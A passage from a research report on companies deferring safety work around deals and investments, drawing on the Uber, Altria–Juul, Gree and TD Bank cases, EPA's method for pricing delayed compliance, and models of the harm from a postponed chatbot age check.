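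Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". In December Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin, and they signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. In *USA v. Sullivan*, Judge McKeown (2025) explains that Uber presented the payment as a bug bounty, a reward that companies offer to researchers who report security flaws. Fortune (2017) reported that Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, learned of the breach that November. A board committee concluded, however, that he took no part in the decision to keep it secret.

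There is good evidence that Sullivan kept quiet because of the FTC investigation. He and his team knew that the news would "play very badly based on previous assertions" to the FTC. Uber had told the agency that its stored data was encrypted, but some of the stolen data was not.

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in late summer 2017. Sullivan soon told him about the hack, but said the hackers had downloaded nothing, and left out the size of both the breach and the payment. The new management began its own investigation while Uber was negotiating with SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. The Washington Times (2017), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Uber told SoftBank about the breach around the beginning of November. Fortune (2017) reported that on 12 November SoftBank and a second investor agreed to lead a group that would put up to $10 billion into Uber, mostly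 by buying existing shares. The public learned of the breach on 21 November.

SoftBank knew about Uber's data breach nearly three weeks before the drivers whose licence numbers the hackers had taken. Uber said in a statement, quoted in techpartner.news' *Uber told SoftBank about data breach before telling public*, that it had a "duty to disclose to a potential investor" even though its information was still "preliminary and incomplete". It told everyone else once its inquiry had finished. Waiting to publish the details was fair, because announcing the wrong numbers would have caused confusion. But if Uber knew enough to warn an investor, it probably knew enough to give its drivers a preliminary warning.

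The SoftBank deal didn't cause the original cover-up, which began a year before the agreement and had a different motive. The dates are consistent with Uber holding back the announcement until SoftBank had committed, since Uber told the public nine days after the agreement, and Khosrowshahi had by then known about the breach in some form for more than two months. But the investors had not yet bought any shares, and existing shareholders still had to decide whether to sell, so waiting a few more weeks would have protected the deal better. The talks gave Uber a reason to tell SoftBank early and may have made the secret harder to keep, but the breach probably came out mainly because of the change of management, as Khosrowshahi fired Sullivan when he discovered the truth.

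Uber paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The FTC withdrew from its earlier settlement with the company and wrote a stricter one, which requires Uber to run a privacy programme for 20 years. In July 2022 Uber admitted concealing the breach, and prosecutors agreed not to charge it. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach* lists the new managers' prompt investigation and disclosure among the reasons. The cover-up also harmed another company, Lynda.com, which the same hackers later broke into and tried to extort.

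A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2025). On appeal, he argued that the jury might have convicted him merely for staying silent, and that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. McKeown and two other judges upheld the conviction without deciding whether silence alone could be enough. Uber accepted that it had a duty to disclose, and the judges concluded that the jury could not reasonably have convicted Sullivan without also finding that he had caused Uber to break that duty. They also rejected his claim that the non-disclosure agreement had made the hack lawful after the fact. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026, ending the appeal (U.S.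 Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

### Juul and Altria

Altria, which makes Marlboro cigarettes, made promises about teenagers while it was negotiating a deal that conflicted with those promises, though it didn't conceal a breach.

In September 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked several e-cigarette companies how they would stop underage use. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that vaping among high school students rose 78% between 2017 and 2018. Altria met the agency on 18 October and a week later announced that it would stop selling its pod-based e-cigarettes, which take replaceable cartridges of nicotine liquid. In a letter quoted by Medical Xpress (2018), Altria wrote that these products would stay off the market until the FDA authorized them or "the youth issue is otherwise addressed". infonews.ca's *FDA questions Juul, Altria commitment to combat teen vaping*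 reports that Altria told the agency that cartridge products "significantly contribute" to the rise in youth vaping.

Altria said it did not believe that its own pods had a current problem with young users, but that "we do not want to risk contributing to the issue", according to Tobacco International (2018). The sacrifice was limited. CSP Daily News reported that about 80% of Altria's e-cigarette sales by volume came from products it kept on the market.

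Altria was also negotiating that October to buy a stake in Juul, which had about 70% of the market and whose pods were popular with teenagers. On 7 December it announced it would close the rest of its own e-cigarette business. On 20 December it announced it was paying $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul, and it planned to use its own distribution network to help Juul sell more widely.

FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wrote to Altria and Juul on 6 February 2019. He told Altria that its plans with Juul "contradict the commitments you made to the FDA" (FDA, 2019). His letter to Juul was milder, saying that its public statements since the deal "seem inconsistent" with what it had told the agency in October (FDA, 2019). Both companies replied that they were going ahead with their plans to keep teenagers from getting their products (Perrone, 2019, *FDA wants new meetings with Juul, Altria on teen vaping*).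 Gottlieb met them in March and called the meeting "difficult" (Tobacco Tactics, *JUUL Labs*, timeline).

Gottlieb's complaint that the deal contradicted what Altria had said seems mostly right, although it was a regulator's accusation and not a legal finding. Altria kept its literal promise, because its pods never came back. It had also said all along that e-cigarettes could help adult smokers, and on its *MO Q3 2018 Earnings Call* (2018) it told investors that it still believed in their long-term potential. But its stated reason for withdrawing the pods, to avoid contributing to youth vaping, applied far more strongly to Juul's. Altria did not reduce its contribution by giving up a small pod business and then buying a third of the largest one.

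Gottlieb asked "What changed?" in an interview with Bloomberg, which suggests that Altria had not told him about the talks. If so, Altria withheld a fact that would have made him doubt the promise, and he could not see the conflict until it announced the deal.

The deal may also have caused the safety measure, since a company in the middle of a deal can have commercial reasons to take a precaution as well as to delay one. The FTC alleged in a 2020 antitrust complaint that JUUL Labs had demanded that Altria leave the e-cigarette market, and that Altria withdrew its pods partly to satisfy this demand. In their defence, Altria and JUUL Labs agreed that the talks had resumed in October but said that Altria acted in response to the FDA's concern. They added that senior managers had told colleagues on 26 September that the main pod product would be withdrawn. The FTC (2022) announced that an administrative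 judge had dismissed the charges. The FTC's commissioners later cancelled the judge's decision and dropped the case, so there is no final ruling on why Altria withdrew the pods.

The FDA's letters carried no fine, but Altria lost money on its investment in Juul. It wrote the investment down by $4.5 billion in October 2019 and by another $4.1 billion three months later, according to Stash's *All About Juul's Warning From the FDA* (2020). Altria had paid $12.8 billion little more than a year earlier, and the write-downs erased about two-thirds of that. It blamed the second loss on a sharp rise in lawsuits against Juul. Due diligence is supposed to lower the price when a seller has safety problems, but Altria paid that amount even though it had already written to a regulator about Juul's safety problem.

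### What carries over to AI

Yahoo broke a duty to file accurate reports with the SEC, and Uber broke a duty to answer the FTC's written questions about unauthorized access to its data. Sullivan's conviction was upheld because of Uber's duty to the FTC. Prosecutors would have had a much weaker case if he had quietly put off a security upgrade. Manufacturers likewise face penalties for reporting dangerous products late. But much AI safety work is voluntary, and a developer that postpones an age check or shortens a test may not have to report it to anyone.

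It is also easier to say when a company should have disclosed a breach than when it should have built a safeguard, because a breach has a date and a number of victims. Even so, the SEC gives companies some discretion over disclosure. When it announced the Yahoo settlement, the SEC (2018) quoted an enforcement director as saying, "We do not second-guess good faith exercises of judgment about cyber-incident disclosure." An AI developer would have far more discretion than Yahoo had, because engineers can disagree in good faith about whether a chatbot needed its age check in January or in August.

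The risk of lying to the other side does apply to deferred safety work. The hypothetical chatbot company that postpones its age check may have no duty to build one. But if its partner asks in due diligence whether staff have raised concerns about minors, and the company falsely says no, it is in much the same position as Yahoo with its spreadsheet. The same risk applies to statements to investors in a prospectus, such as Anthropic's disclosure of its training delay. However, a buyer has to ask, and the law protects the buyer's money rather than the teenagers using the chatbot.

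Uber's case shows how much those two interests can differ. Uber warned SoftBank before SoftBank committed any money, but told its drivers only later. An AI developer could likewise show an investor its worst test results under a confidentiality agreement and meet every duty it owes that investor without telling its users anything.

Altria's case is probably the closest to AI, because it concerned a company's own statements about what it would do to protect young people. When the deal seemed to undermine those statements, the FDA first asked for a meeting. The FDA could at least decide which e-cigarettes stayed on sale, whereas AI developers generally don't need a regulator's permission to release a chatbot.

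None of these cases can show how often silence pays, because all three came to light.

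## How do regulators punish and price delay?

Regulators can punish delay most easily when a law already requires the work or sets a deadline for it. The penalties can then be much heavier than the $35 million Yahoo paid for hiding a breach. Two American executives received prison sentences after their companies reported a fire hazard about six months late, and TD Bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion after postponing controls against money laundering for years. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculates how much money a company gains by complying late, so that it can recover the gain through a penalty. But a penalty equal to the gain deters delay only if the company is fairly sure of being caught.

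### The Gree dehumidifiers

Gree Electric Appliances of Zhuhai, a Chinese manufacturer, made more than two million dehumidifiers that its group sold in the United States between 2007 and 2013. Charley Loh and Simon Chu ran and partly owned Gree USA and a second company, which together imported most of the dehumidifiers.

US law requires manufacturers, importers and retailers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) "immediately" when they have good reason to think a product has a dangerous defect. Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025) explains that the CPSC takes this to mean within 24 hours. A company that is unsure may investigate first, but the CPSC presumes that ten working days are enough. Directors and officers can go to prison for knowingly and willfully breaking the rule.

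The fullest account of the delay is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024). It gives the prosecutors' side, though a jury had already convicted Loh and Chu by then. In July 2012 the two men saw a YouTube video of one of their dehumidifiers burning. On 19 September they met representatives of the Chinese manufacturer, confirmed the defects and agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months. Over the following months more customers reported fires, an outside laboratory confirmed the danger, and the men's lawyer warned them that they had to report it.

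They first reported to the CPSC in March 2013 but did not mention the defects. In April they described the dehumidifiers as "safe for use as intended". They stopped selling them in June. The recall came in September 2013, about a year after the meeting.

The prosecutors said the two men wanted to avoid the cost of a recall, protect their brand and keep selling their inventory. From January to April 2013 alone, their companies sold 285,596 defective dehumidifiers to retailers. At the lowest retail price, $170, these were worth about $48.6 million.

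Recall notices linked more than 450 fires and $19 million of property damage to the dehumidifiers, and the CPSC has warned that four deaths may be connected to them. The delay did not cause all of this harm, since the dehumidifiers had been on sale for years, but a prompt report might have prevented two sales that led to fires. One couple bought their dehumidifier in December 2012, three months after the meeting. It caught fire in 2017, causing at least $528,300 of damage and forcing them out of their home for about 11 months. Another customer bought one in October 2012, and it set fire to the house within seven weeks.

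### What the delay cost Gree and its executives

The punishment took almost 13 years to complete. In March 2016 the CPSC approved a civil penalty of $15.45 million. In 2021 Gree's parent company and its Hong Kong exporter accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off as long as a company meets certain conditions. The penalties totaled $91 million, including the earlier $15.45 million. Gree USA pleaded guilty and received a $500,000 fine in April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gree Subsidiary Sentenced for Failure to Report Dangerous Dehumidifiers*. This was the first criminal case against companies under the Consumer Product Safety Act.

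In November 2023 a jury convicted Loh and Chu of conspiring to defraud the CPSC and failing to report the defects, but acquitted them of wire fraud. Prosecutors wanted ten years in prison for each man, and the defence asked for probation. In June 2025 Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Loh to 40 months and Chu to 38. She said their reputation and finances had been "more important to them than the risk to consumers", according to Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025). Both men appealed against their convictions and sentences to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the law firm Cooley. The case's weight as a precedent depends on that court.

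The sentences depended partly on how much consumers had lost, which was hard to determine. Prosecutors calculated a loss of at least $306 million if they counted every dehumidifier the two companies had sold since 2010. Counting only a fifth of those sold from January to April 2013 gave about $9.7 million. The defence argued that there was no loss, because the men had deceived the CPSC, which had lost no money. Fischer rejected that argument and settled on a range of $9.5 million to $25 million, as Arnold & Porter explains.

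Prison was a far heavier punishment for the two men than their fines. Loh was fined $12,000 and Chu $5,000, together less than 0.3% of the more than $6 million in bonuses their companies had paid them for work related to the dehumidifiers. Prosecutors did not ask the court to confiscate the men's gains, because the available financial records were too limited.

### The manufacturer's part in the delay

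Loh's lawyer, Richard Steingard, told the judge that the Chinese manufacturer had pressed his client to delay the recall and had then received a lenient agreement. A prosecutor called this a distraction. She said it was practically impossible to prosecute individuals who live in China, and that punishing a company does not affect how the law treats its executives.

The argument is a plausible explanation of the timing. The manufacturer had promised to compensate the importers for recalled dehumidifiers, and Loh later demanded more than $32 million from it. An importer that expects its supplier to pay for a recall has good reason not to announce one against the supplier's wishes. But Loh and Chu also gained from the extra sales, so pressure from the manufacturer was probably only part of the reason for the delay.

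Pressure from their supplier did not excuse Loh and Chu either, because each had their own duty to report. Similarly, an AI developer with a legal duty to report a danger would still have to do so if a cloud company or investor asked it to wait. Where the safety work is voluntary, the partner's request might be enough to delay it.

### TD Bank's postponed controls

Large banks look for money laundering with software that checks transactions against rules, called scenarios, and flags suspicious transactions for staff to review. The US arm of TD Bank, a Canadian group, added no new scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022. From January 2018 to April 2024, its software failed to check 92% of transactions, worth more than $18 trillion. TD admitted this in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, part of its guilty plea in October 2024.

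Senior executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US money-laundering controls in 2021 than in 2018, although its profits rose by about 26% over the same period. The statement describes several projects that suffered:

- **High-risk customers.** In 2015 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told TD to watch these customers more closely. TD began work on new scenarios in 2016, put the project on hold that October for lack of resources, briefly revived it, and then stopped again partly because of "cost". It told the OCC in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that the scenarios were in development, but never put them into use.
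- **New scenarios and manual checks.** In August 2019 executives planning the next year's budget listed projects that they had an "opportunity to push out to future years". They postponed two, and the bank never completed either.
- **Zelle, a service for sending money by phone.** TD launched it in April 2017 but did not screen any of the payments until March 2020. Even then, the scenarios mostly looked for customers who moved about $10,000 within five days, while TD limited customers to $10,000 of Zelle transfers in 30 days.

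This is much better evidence of motive than exists for any of the AI companies, because cost appears as a reason for the delays in both the bank's own records and its staff's statements. It also shows how deferral can turn into cancellation. In 2019 the executives may have meant to return to the projects, but the budget stayed flat, so the projects were just as hard to pay for the next year. Meanwhile, the OCC heard three years in a row that the scenarios for high-risk customers were coming.

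Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One man's network accounted for about $474 million of that, and he gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards to keep his transactions going.

TD agreed to pay the Justice Department $1.8 billion and accept an independent monitor. OCC (2024) announced a further $450 million penalty and a limit on the size of the US business. In May 2026 that limit, $434 billion of assets, was still in force, and TD expected to spend US$500 million on compliance that financial year, according to American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD*. It isn't clear how much TD saved by postponing the work, so the penalties can't be compared with the savings.

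### The deal TD lost

TD agreed in February 2022 to buy First Horizon, a Memphis bank, for $13.4 billion, but the two banks called off the deal in May 2023. TD Bank Group's *TD Bank and First Horizon Mutually Agree to Terminate Merger Agreement* (2023) said only that TD had no timetable for regulators' approval, for reasons unrelated to First Horizon. BNN Bloomberg's *TD's transaction practices drew regulator scrutiny on nixed deal* cites an unnamed person who said regulators were concerned about TD's anti-money-laundering controls. TD paid First Horizon $200 million on top of a $25 million reimbursement, according to Bloomberg News' *TD Bank and First Horizon Agree to Terminate $13 Billion Merger* (2023).

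TD had been postponing its controls for years before it agreed to buy First Horizon, so the purchase can't explain most of the delay. TD did put a project for better Zelle scenarios on hold in late 2021, a few months before the agreement. But the recorded reason was that Zelle was not "an exposed risk or regulatory need", and the statement of facts does not mention the purchase.

The deal may even have sped up some of the work. TD switched off several scenarios for large cash transactions in about 2011 and left them off until late 2022, when it was waiting for approval to buy First Horizon. Banking Dive, citing the Capitol Forum, reports that TD's executives knew by November 2022 that US agencies had found failings serious enough to endanger the purchase. The timing doesn't prove that the deal prompted the change, but it fits the idea that a company will fix a problem sooner if the problem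 could block a deal.

Bank regulators had this influence because TD needed their approval. An AI developer can generally close a funding round or licence deal without approval from anyone who checks its safety work, so unfinished safety work is less likely to block the deal.

### How EPA calculates the benefit of delay

A company that buys $10 million of pollution equipment two years late still pays for it, but it can invest the money elsewhere in the meantime. It also saves two years of running costs, which it will never have to pay. EPA built a computer model called BEN, short for "benefit", in 1984 to put a figure on these gains. EPA (2005) sets out the method, which has four main steps:

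1. Estimate what the company would have paid if it had complied on time, and what it paid by complying late.
2. Discount both sets of payments to the date when the company should have complied. Discounting reduces later payments, because money that a company keeps for longer can earn a return.
3. Subtract the late payments from the on-time payments. The difference is the benefit on the due date.
4. Add a return on that benefit up to the date when the company pays the penalty.

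Suppose the equipment costs $10 million, running it costs $2 million at the end of each year, and the company complies two years late. At a rate of 8%, a payment made after n years is worth the payment divided by 1.08ⁿ on the due date. Leaving out tax and inflation, the values on the due date are:

| Cost | On time | Two years late | Gain from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $10.00 million | $8.57 million | $1.43 million |
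| Running costs, first year | $1.85 million | None | $1.85 million |
| Running costs, second year | $1.71 million | None | $1.71 million |
| Total | $13.57 million | $8.57 million | $4.99 million |

The benefit is about $5.0 million on the due date. If the company pays the penalty four years later, the benefit grows to $4.99 million × 1.08⁴, or about $6.8 million.

More than 70% of this benefit comes from running costs, because the company never has to pay them for the months it delayed. So delay is especially profitable when safety work consists mainly of such costs, for example the salaries of staff who monitor a system.

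The fourth step matters because enforcement is slow. Gree's civil penalty came three and a half years after the September 2012 meeting. If the company in the example paid only $5.0 million after four years, the payment would be worth about $3.7 million when discounted back to the due date, and the company would keep the rest of its gain.

The benefit also depends on the rate. At 20%, which might suit a fast-growing company with profitable uses for its money, the benefit would be $6.1 million on the due date and $12.7 million four years later. Such uses include hiring more employees, advertising and research, according to training notes from NEWMOA, an association of state environmental officials in the north-eastern United States (NEWMOA, 2022).

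The real model also adjusts for inflation and for the tax a company saves by spending money on compliance. EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models* says the agency updates the tax, inflation and discount rates every year. EPA uses BEN mainly to negotiate settlements. If a case goes to trial, an expert witness makes an independent calculation and defends it.

### Why recovering the benefit is not enough

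A penalty equal to the benefit cancels a company's gain from delay only if regulators catch the company. Suppose the company in the example thinks it has a 25% chance of being caught. Its expected penalty is worth $1.25 million on the due date, a quarter of the $5.0 million it gains, so it expects to come out $3.75 million ahead. To remove that expected gain, the penalty would have to equal the benefit divided by the chance of being caught, which is $20 million on the due date or about $27 million four years later.

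In addition to the benefit, EPA asks for a "gravity component" that reflects how serious the violation was and is meant to leave the violator worse off than companies that complied. In this example, delay would remain profitable unless that component exceeded $20 million, about three times the benefit that EPA recovers.

Detection of late reporting is especially uncertain because regulators rely on companies to report themselves. The CPSC is a small agency that oversees more than 15,000 kinds of product. In Loh's case, the U.S. Department of Justice's main argument for a long sentence was that executives who hide a danger are hard to catch and will weigh quick profits against "the risk of getting caught". Fischer thought that other executives would probably hear about the case from their lawyers anyway. Prosecutors have continued to use the law. In April 2026, a court fined Royal Sovereign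 International $8 million for failing to report dangerous air conditioners, according to Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026).

BEN also leaves out harm to other people, because it measures only what the violator gained. One comment to EPA proposed basing penalties on the company's benefit or the environmental damage, whichever was smaller. EPA rejected this. Under that rule, a company that saved $5 million and caused $1 million of damage would pay $1 million and keep $4 million. EPA also thought that damage was very hard to value in money and that regulators should weigh it when they write the regulations. These are good reasons not to reduce a penalty when the damage is small. But when a cheap safeguard would have prevented serious harm, the benefit alone is far too low a penalty, and the gravity component has to make up the difference.

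BEN leaves out competitive advantage because it assumes that a company would have earned the same revenue whether or not it complied. That is reasonable for a factory that installs a filter late, but not for a company whose product was illegal to sell. EPA gives the example of a company selling the banned pesticide DDT on the black market. It looks at such cases individually because no standard formula can cover them.

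Gree's case was more like the second kind, since much of the gain came from selling dehumidifiers that should have been off the market. A chatbot company could gain similarly by keeping teenage users whom an age check would have restricted, and BEN would not include any of that gain.

The same method applies to the hypothetical chatbot company that postpones a $4 million age check from January to July. Suppose a law had required the check in January. If the company builds it six months late, it gains only about $150,000 at 8%. If the partner's system replaces the check, which management thinks is 60% likely, the company avoids the whole $4 million. On average, delay therefore gains the company about $2.5 million.

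Waiting also costs the company $1 million, its share of the expected harm. If it were certain to be caught, a penalty equal to what it saves by waiting would leave it $1 million worse off, so it would build the check on time. With a 50% chance of being caught, the expected penalty falls to about $1.2 million, and the company would gain about $0.2 million by waiting. The other $4 million of expected harm would still fall on its users and their families.

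## How does delay change the risk of harm?

Delay usually does more harm the longer it lasts and the faster the product is growing. If a chatbot gains 10% more users every month, a second six months without a safeguard leads to nearly twice as many preventable incidents as the first. Some harm, such as misuse of a stolen model, continues even after the safeguard is in place. Nobody has measured these effects for AI deals. The nearest evidence is on workplace injuries, which rise under some kinds of financial pressure but have fallen after some takeovers.

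### Counting preventable harm

A simple formula gives the harm that a delay allows:

preventable harm = e × h × (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)

U₁ and Uₙ are the numbers of users in the first and last months of the exposure window, the period when people use the product without the planned safeguard. The harm rate h is the number of serious incidents per user per month, and the effectiveness e is the share of those incidents the safeguard would stop. The sum in brackets counts user-months, so one person who uses the product for six months adds six.

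Suppose the hypothetical chatbot company that postpones its age check from January to July has one million users in January and grows 10% a month. Suppose also that there are two serious incidents per million users each month, and that the check would stop 60% of them. In January, the delay allows 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 preventable incidents. By June, the company has 1.61 million users, and the delay allows 1.9 preventable incidents that month.

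| Length of delay | Users in the last month | Preventable incidents in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.21 million | 4.0 |
| 6 months | 1.61 million | 9.3 |
| 9 months | 2.14 million | 16.3 |
| 12 months | 2.85 million | 25.7 |

While the product is growing, each extra month of delay allows more preventable incidents than the month before. The first six months allow about 9, and the next six allow about 16.

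The harm rate is the hardest number to estimate. If it were 0.2 incidents per million user-months instead of two, a six-month delay would allow about 0.9 preventable incidents on average. If incidents happen independently, there would be about a 40% chance that none occurred. If none occurred, the company might wrongly conclude that waiting had been safe.

An average rate can also hide who is at risk. Suppose a tenth of the users are under 18 and all the incidents happen to them. The rate among these users is then 20 per million user-months, ten times the average. A manager who looks only at the average would underestimate how many incidents a safeguard for minors could prevent.

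### Harm that continues after the fix

Suppose a developer postpones better security for its model weights, and each month there is a 1% chance that someone steals them. The chance of getting through six months without a theft is 0.99⁶, or 94.1%, so the chance of a theft is about 5.9%.

The better security would still leave some risk. If it cut the monthly chance of theft to 0.2%, the six-month chance would be 1.2%, and a six-month delay would add about 4.7 percentage points. Over two years, a developer that upgraded at once would face a 4.7% chance of theft. One that waited six months before upgrading would face a 9.2% chance, almost double, even though it had the better security for three-quarters of that time.

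Finishing a delayed age check can't undo a death that has already happened, but it prevents further deaths of the same kind. If someone copies a model's weights before a security upgrade is finished, the upgrade does nothing to prevent further harm from that copy. The thief can run the model without the developer's filters and train it further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

The risk from delaying security work depends on the model. A criminal may have little use for the weights of a small entertainment chatbot, but could do a lot of damage with a model that can find flaws in widely used software. A stolen model also loses some of its value as better ones become available, so a security delay is probably most dangerous just after a developer has trained a model that is well ahead of the others.

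The 1% figure is invented, and outsiders have little basis for a better one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI developers on safety, doesn't assess their spending on weight security because developers rarely disclose it.

A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can update it for everyone at once, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can't add a missing safeguard to the copies people have already downloaded. Product recalls have a similar limit. One of Gree's defective dehumidifiers caused a house fire four years after the recall.

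### Why a late safeguard can cost more

Developers can build some safeguards into a model during training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters when developers start. The researchers trained several versions of a small language model, each on 600 billion tokens of text. One version trained on safe text alone throughout. The others were given safety material, such as harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger and examples of how to refuse a request. One of these got the material from the start, while others got it after training on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of training.

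Starting later was sometimes better. With ordinary text generation, the models that started 20% or 60% of the way through were the safest immediately after this training, and the one that never got the material was the least safe. But starting at the beginning worked best with a method that steers the model away from text it recognizes as potentially unsafe, and it didn't appear to make the model less capable. The models were small (1.7 billion parameters), so the best starting point may be different for large commercial models.

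These were all delays within one training run. A developer that waits until training is over has to train the model again or rely on methods that work on a finished model. Sam and colleagues describe these methods as brittle, because even harmless further training can weaken them.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives another reason to act before training. It filtered dangerous material out of the training data, then tried to undo the effect by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than the alternatives in all but one of the tests. A developer that skips the filtering to save a few weeks can't add it later without repeating the training, which for a large model costs far more than the filtering would have.

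A company can add an age check to a finished product at any time, but the work involved grows with the number of users. Suppose 90% of the chatbot's users are adults and the check wrongly treats 5% of them as minors. In January, 45,000 adults would need a way to prove their age, and by July about 80,000 would.

People also get used to the product as it is. A teenager who has talked to the same character every evening for a year may find its sudden loss distressing, so a company may decide to withdraw it gradually. Character.AI, for example, gave users under 18 almost four weeks' notice before it ended their open-ended chats, and limited their chat time in the meantime. Gradual withdrawal can be kinder, but it exposes users to the risk for longer.

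If growing attachment also makes harm more likely, the earlier calculation underestimates the harm from delay. Suppose the harm rate in the chatbot example rises by 5% a month as people spend more time with their characters. A six-month delay then allows about 11 preventable incidents instead of 9, and another six months adds about 25 instead of 16.

The company can also come to depend on its teenage users. Once it has hired staff and promised investors growth on the basis of those users, restricting them costs more than it would have at the start.

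### When waiting adds little risk

If a developer holds back a release until the safeguard is ready, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the model has no outside users in the meantime, so the formula gives zero.

Holding back a release doesn't remove every risk. The developer's own staff may be using the model, and thieves can steal its weights before the public has heard of it. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI completed outside testing only after broad use within the company. Delaying training, as Anthropic did in 2026, also avoids these risks because there is no new model to steal or misuse.

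Waiting can also be worthwhile if it leads to a better safeguard. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. A company deciding when to launch an age check has a similar problem.

Better information is a good reason to wait only when upgrading later would be difficult or expensive. Suppose two more months of testing would raise the share of incidents that the age check stops from 60% to 75%. A company that launches the weaker check in January and never improves it would prevent about 26 incidents over the year. A company that waits for the better check would prevent none for two months, catch up in the eighth month, and prevent about 29 over the year. A company that launches the weaker check in January and upgrades it in March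 would prevent about 31.

The effect of a delay also depends on what the company expects to learn during it. Engineers might learn from two months of testing which adults the age check misjudges. Closing a deal mostly settles price and ownership, so it improves the safeguard only if the partner brings something useful, such as its own age-check system or data on how teenagers get around one.

A temporary measure can reduce the harm while the company waits. The chatbot company might switch off romantic characters for accounts that give an age under 18. If this started in January and stopped 30% of incidents, half as many as the full check would, delaying the full check by six months would allow about 4.6 preventable incidents instead of 9.3.

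### Money and workplace injuries

US employers have to log serious workplace injuries, so researchers can compare a company's safety record with its finances. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, made this comparison for about 25,000 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. They expected companies short of money to cut safety spending early, because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure.

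A study that compared each workplace with itself over time found more injuries after the parent company had taken on more debt. An increase in debt equal to about 22% of the company's assets was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries did not predict later debt, which makes it less likely that the costs of accidents caused the borrowing.

Cohn and Wardlaw then looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

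- In 2004 a temporary tax cut let US companies bring home foreign profits at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008 the financial crisis hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
- Changes in oil prices gave oil companies more or less cash for their other businesses.

The researchers compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones, and in each case more cash was associated with fewer injuries. They estimated that a typical change in cash flow (one standard deviation) would change the injury rate by about 8% to 12%.

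No single comparison is conclusive. The affected workplaces in the oil comparison belonged to only 19 companies, and in the crisis comparison the two groups' injury rates were already moving differently before the crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that a shortage of money is still the most likely explanation, because any other cause would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated events.

This supports the idea that a start-up might neglect safety work until a funding round closes. It is much less relevant to a developer as well funded as Anthropic.

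Plenty of money doesn't guarantee safety, however. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that rising metal prices increased injuries and safety violations at US metal mines. Events that gave mines more cash without raising prices reduced injuries. Higher prices make it more expensive to stop production for safety. A well-funded AI developer with fast-growing demand is probably more like a mine during a price boom than like a company short of cash.

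Lenders and investors can also create pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety worsened when lenders gained control over companies that had broken the terms of their loans, and attributes this to cost cuts the lenders pushed for. These companies are often already in trouble, so the lenders' effect is harder to isolate. AI developers get much of their money by selling shares, which gives investors different rights from those of lenders.

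### Targets, takeovers and listings

A deal gives managers a date by which they want the company to look good. Publicly traded companies face a similar deadline every quarter, when investors compare their profits with analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or just beat the forecasts with those that missed or comfortably beat them. A company that barely reaches the forecast is more likely to have strained to do so.

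OHS Insider's *new study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies. After allowing for other differences, the gap was 5% to 15%. Among companies that met or just beat forecasts, injuries were higher where optional spending, which can include training and supervision, had been cut and where employees had produced more. Both patterns suggest that managers neglected safety to reach the target, but the researchers did not observe those decisions.

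The link between earnings expectations and workplace injuries was weaker where injuries cost the company more or where someone was monitoring safety. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel list three such settings: heavily unionized industries, states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more, and companies with many government contracts, since governments often refuse to hire contractors with poor safety records. AI companies may have fewer of these restraints, because chatbot users have no union and most developers' revenue doesn't depend on passing a government safety check.

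Takeovers can improve safety. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) examines US companies that were publicly traded until private equity firms, which buy companies to resell at a profit, bought them between 1997 and 2007. The study matched each workplace with up to five similar ones in the same industry and compared the four years before the buyout with the four years after. Annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, or 11% to 15%. Government inspectors also found fewer violations, so underreporting probably doesn't fully explain the drop in injuries.

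The improvement appeared only in the second year after the buyout. Executives told the researchers that the new owners had monitored operations more closely, and changes like that take time to work. If an AI developer defers safety work until a deal closes, the benefit may likewise come well after the closing date. The researchers found no such improvement at companies that were already privately owned, as most AI start-ups are.

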